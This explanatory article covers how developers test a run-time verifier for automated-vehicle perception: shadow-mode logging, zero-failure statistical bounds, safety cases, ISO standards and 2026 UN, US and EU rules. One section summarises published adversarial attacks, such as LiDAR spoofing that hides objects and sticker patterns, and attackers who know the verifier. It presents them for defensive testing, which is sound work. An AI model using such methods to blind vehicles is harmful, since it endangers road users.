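In the last stage, which engineers often call shadow mode, the verifier runs in vehicles on public roads, and the vehicles log its alarms instead of braking. This tests the verifier under the natural mix of traffic and weather and the real computing load, for enough hours to measure a low false-alarm rate.

The log records alarms, so it is far more useful for finding false alarms than missed ones. If the detector and the verifier both miss a cyclist who then gets out of the way, the log contains no entry. The developer can look for such cases in other records, such as hard braking by a safety driver or an object first detected at 12 metres when the view ahead was unobstructed to 60 metres. Such an object was probably there earlier. The developer should also review a random sample of frames without alarms, although dangerous misses are so rare that the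 sample may contain none.

Near misses can provide an earlier warning than crashes. GlobalAutoRegs summarises an October 2026 European Commission paper that tested near-miss indicators on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883, and time to collision did so with an AUROC of 0.832. Both require measuring the other road user, so a vehicle that has missed that road user can't calculate them from its own object list.

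Silent running also can't show what would have happened if the vehicle had responded to an alarm. The vehicle didn't brake, so nobody knows whether the driver behind would have stopped in time. To find out, the developer needs track tests and a gradual release that starts with mild responses.

### What a clean test can prove

Suppose a system fails in a share *p* of encounters. The probability of seeing no failure in *n* independent encounters is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

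$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 3,000 clean encounters, the bound is 1 in 1,000. The true rate may be much lower, but the test can't show it. Even a few failures raise the bound considerably:

| Failures in 3,000 encounters | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.16% |
| 2 | 0.21% |
| 5 | 0.35% |

A miss rate of 1 in 1,000 is not very safe. Suppose a vehicle meets an object it must brake for once every ten hours, and the detector and verifier both miss the same 1 in 1,000 of these objects. One vehicle would drive at an unseen object once every 10,000 hours. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles, each driving ten hours a day, would do so once a day.

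The bound applies only to the kind of trial the developer counted. To claim that the verifier fails to flag fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the detector's misses, the developer needs a test with 3,000 misses in which the verifier flags every one. If the detector misses 1% of objects, this takes about 300,000 encounters. Testing each condition separately multiplies the number of encounters needed. Five kinds of weather, three levels of light and four types of road make 60 combinations, or 180,000 encounters at 3,000 each. Aslam and colleagues cite an estimate that validating motorway driving could take 6.62 billion kilometres.

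The trials must also be independent. Thirty frames of one pedestrian are one encounter, and 100 encounters in the same street share its lighting and layout. A common rough correction for encounters in groups of *m*, with a correlation of ρ within each group, is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

If 3,000 encounters come from 30 streets, with 100 per street and ρ = 0.05, there are about 504 effective trials, and the bound rises from 0.1% to about 0.6%.

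A developer who finds a failure, fixes it and then repeats the same 3,000 encounters without a failure can't claim the 3/*n* bound, because the fix was designed for those encounters. Claiming the bound requires a clean run on new encounters.

### Attackers who know about the verifier

These statistics cover failures caused by weather, traffic and chance, but not attacks, in which someone deliberately chooses an input that makes perception fail. Some attacks hide a real object, for example with a printed pattern or by interfering with a sensor. Others create a false obstacle, such as one in the LiDAR data. Sämann and colleagues mention patterns on stickers, which an attacker can put on an object or on the camera lens.

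An attack that hides an object from the detector also defeats any verifier that runs only when the detector reports an object. An independent detector on another sensor makes objects harder to hide but gives the attacker a new target. If one false obstacle in the verifier's data is enough to trigger emergency braking, the attacker can stop the vehicle without fooling the main detector.

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle at High Speed and Long Distance*, tested attacks outdoors by aiming lasers at the LiDAR of a vehicle driving at 60 km/h, from as far as 110 metres away. Their object-removal attack succeeded at least 96% of the time and kept working until the vehicle was about 20 metres away, roughly its braking distance. A geometric verifier that uses the same LiDAR as the detector would miss the object too.

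In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested published attacks on the sign recognition in commercial vehicles. Some attacks succeeded every time against a particular function, but overall success rates were much lower than earlier tests on academic models suggested. One likely reason is that many commercial systems keep a sign in memory once they have recognised it, so an attack that hides the sign in most frames can still fail. A developer should therefore test attacks on the whole vehicle throughout its approach to a sign, as well as on single frames.

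The developer must also assume that the attacker knows about the verifier. Suppose 1,000 patterns fool the detector and the verifier catches 990 of them. The verifier will catch an attacker who picks a pattern at random 99% of the time, but an attacker who owns the same model of car can test the patterns in private and use one of the ten it always misses. Ferreira and colleagues warn that attacks are likely to fool general-purpose monitors and that detecting them requires dedicated monitors.

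Developers often underestimate attackers who know how a defence works. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, defeated thirteen published defences for neural networks, even though their creators had tried to test them against informed attackers. The most useful test is to give a separate team full access to the verifier's design and a reward for breaking it. Even if the team fails, the 3/*n* rule doesn't apply, because a more skilful attacker isn't a random draw from the same population.

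### From test results to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It breaks a main claim into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. According to Sämann and colleagues, test metrics provide the statistical part of that evidence, and records of the development process provide another part.

For the requirement worked out earlier, the main claim might be that on a dry road at up to 50 km/h, the vehicle does not hit a stationary solid object that comes into view at 30 metres or more. The case for the verifier could then look like this:

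| Claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The detector or the verifier reports the object by the sixth frame | Joint results on labelled encounters | Objects missing from the labels |
| The vehicle stops in time after the report | Injected misses in simulation, and track tests | Injected misses that are easier than real ones |
| One fault rarely disables both components | Joint failure counts, and an analysis of shared sensors, power, clocks and labels | Rare causes that the test never included |
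| Needless braking causes less harm than the verifier prevents | False alarms during silent running | Drivers behind who react badly to real braking |
| The evidence still applies after an update | Repeated tests, and monitoring in service | Missed alarms that leave no record |

The last column is the most valuable to a reviewer, because a case that lists only successful tests can look convincing even when every test has the same gap. Each entry in that column should lead to a further test, a restriction on where the vehicle may drive, or an explicit decision to accept the risk.

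### What the ISO standards require

Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) cover different parts of the safety case, but none sets a maximum rate of missed objects.

ISO 26262, last revised in 2018, covers malfunctions such as a broken chip or a software bug. Developers rate each hazard by its severity, how often the situation arises and how well people can control it. These ratings determine how strict the safety requirements are. Developers may split a strict requirement between two components, such as a detector and a verifier, only if the components are sufficiently independent. To show this, they must analyse whether a single cause could make both components fail and whether a fault in one could spread to the other. A verifier that reads the detector's feature maps would have difficulty meeting this condition.

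A detector can also miss a pedestrian in low sun when nothing is broken. ISO 21448 (2022), "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers such cases. Developers look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, reduce the risk in the known ones, and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptable. A run-time check is one way to reduce the risk, but the developer has to show that it works in the triggering condition, here low sun. The work continues after release, because vehicles will encounter conditions that nobody foresaw. Sämann and colleagues criticised the 2019 version for considering machine learning only in systems where a driver remains responsible.

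ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both standards to artificial intelligence. It is a publicly available specification, which is an earlier-stage and less settled document than a full standard. It covers safety requirements for AI components, the quality of their data, the assurance argument, and measures during operation, which can include run-time monitoring. Missing labels therefore belong in the safety case as a possible cause of harm, along with bugs and broken hardware.

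A deeper difficulty, according to Aslam and colleagues, is that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 presuppose complete requirements. Engineers can require a network to detect pedestrians, but they can't specify which pixels make a pedestrian. A requirement about objects, distances and frames avoids part of the problem because engineers can test it without knowing how the network recognises objects. But it doesn't determine which objects and conditions the test must include.

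### UN and national rules in late 2026

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted two closely related sets of rules for automated driving systems. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale and recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a separate 1998 agreement, whose members include the United States and China.

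Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect in late January 2027. UN News had expected the wait to be about a month. The global technical regulation has no direct legal effect. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country is expected to begin its own process for adopting all or part of it, and may conclude that it can't.

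The draft rules centre on the safety case. Under them, the system "shall detect and respond to objects and events relevant to" the driving task, as quoted in Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The rules set no numerical limits and prescribe no technology, so manufacturers do not have to meet a particular miss rate or use a separate verifier. They must run an audited safety management system, show that their simulations are credible, and report safety-relevant events after release. Authorities can demand demonstrations and further tests.

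This lets developers choose a suitable verifier, but much depends on how well an authority can judge the argument. GlobalAutoRegs summarises papers for a UN meeting in October 2026. In one, the United Kingdom points out that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching assessment. Japan proposes examining whether end-to-end networks need their own requirements, because their decisions are hard to trace after an accident. In another paper, the United Kingdom considers approving a driving system separately from the vehicle, which would avoid repeated assessments but could let a supplier withhold information. A carmaker would need some of that information to show that its verifier and the supplier's detector don't share a cause of failure.

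The United States has no federal regulation specific to automated driving systems, and manufacturers certify their own vehicles against the general safety standards. NHTSA plans to introduce measurable requirements for driving behaviour. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, told Bloomberg that a manufacturer should be able to "know with certainty" whether a vehicle complies, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The agency aims to finish the rulemaking before President Trump's term ends. It is also collecting comments until July 2027 on new voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases.

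A fixed test is easier to enforce than a safety case, but manufacturers can tune their systems to it, much as a developer can tune a threshold to the test data. A regulator could reduce this problem by varying the test's objects, positions and lighting without announcing the changes in advance, as long as the pass mark stays clear.

The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill in Congress, would require manufacturers of automated vehicles to produce a safety case. The Lobby News' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) reports that a House subcommittee forwarded it by 12 votes to 11 in February, and it was still in committee in May. A separate proposal would require safety cases for heavy commercial vehicles but leave out most robotaxis, as Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* explains.

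The European Union already approves fully automated vehicles under a 2022 regulation. The manufacturer must document that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks in the relevant scenarios throughout its lifetime. According to Europalov, the EU has limited these approvals to small series of at most 1,500 registrations per vehicle type a year. Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 24 March 2026 lifts the limit for automated valet parking. China told the UN working party in January that its national regulation builds on the global draft and adds more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*.
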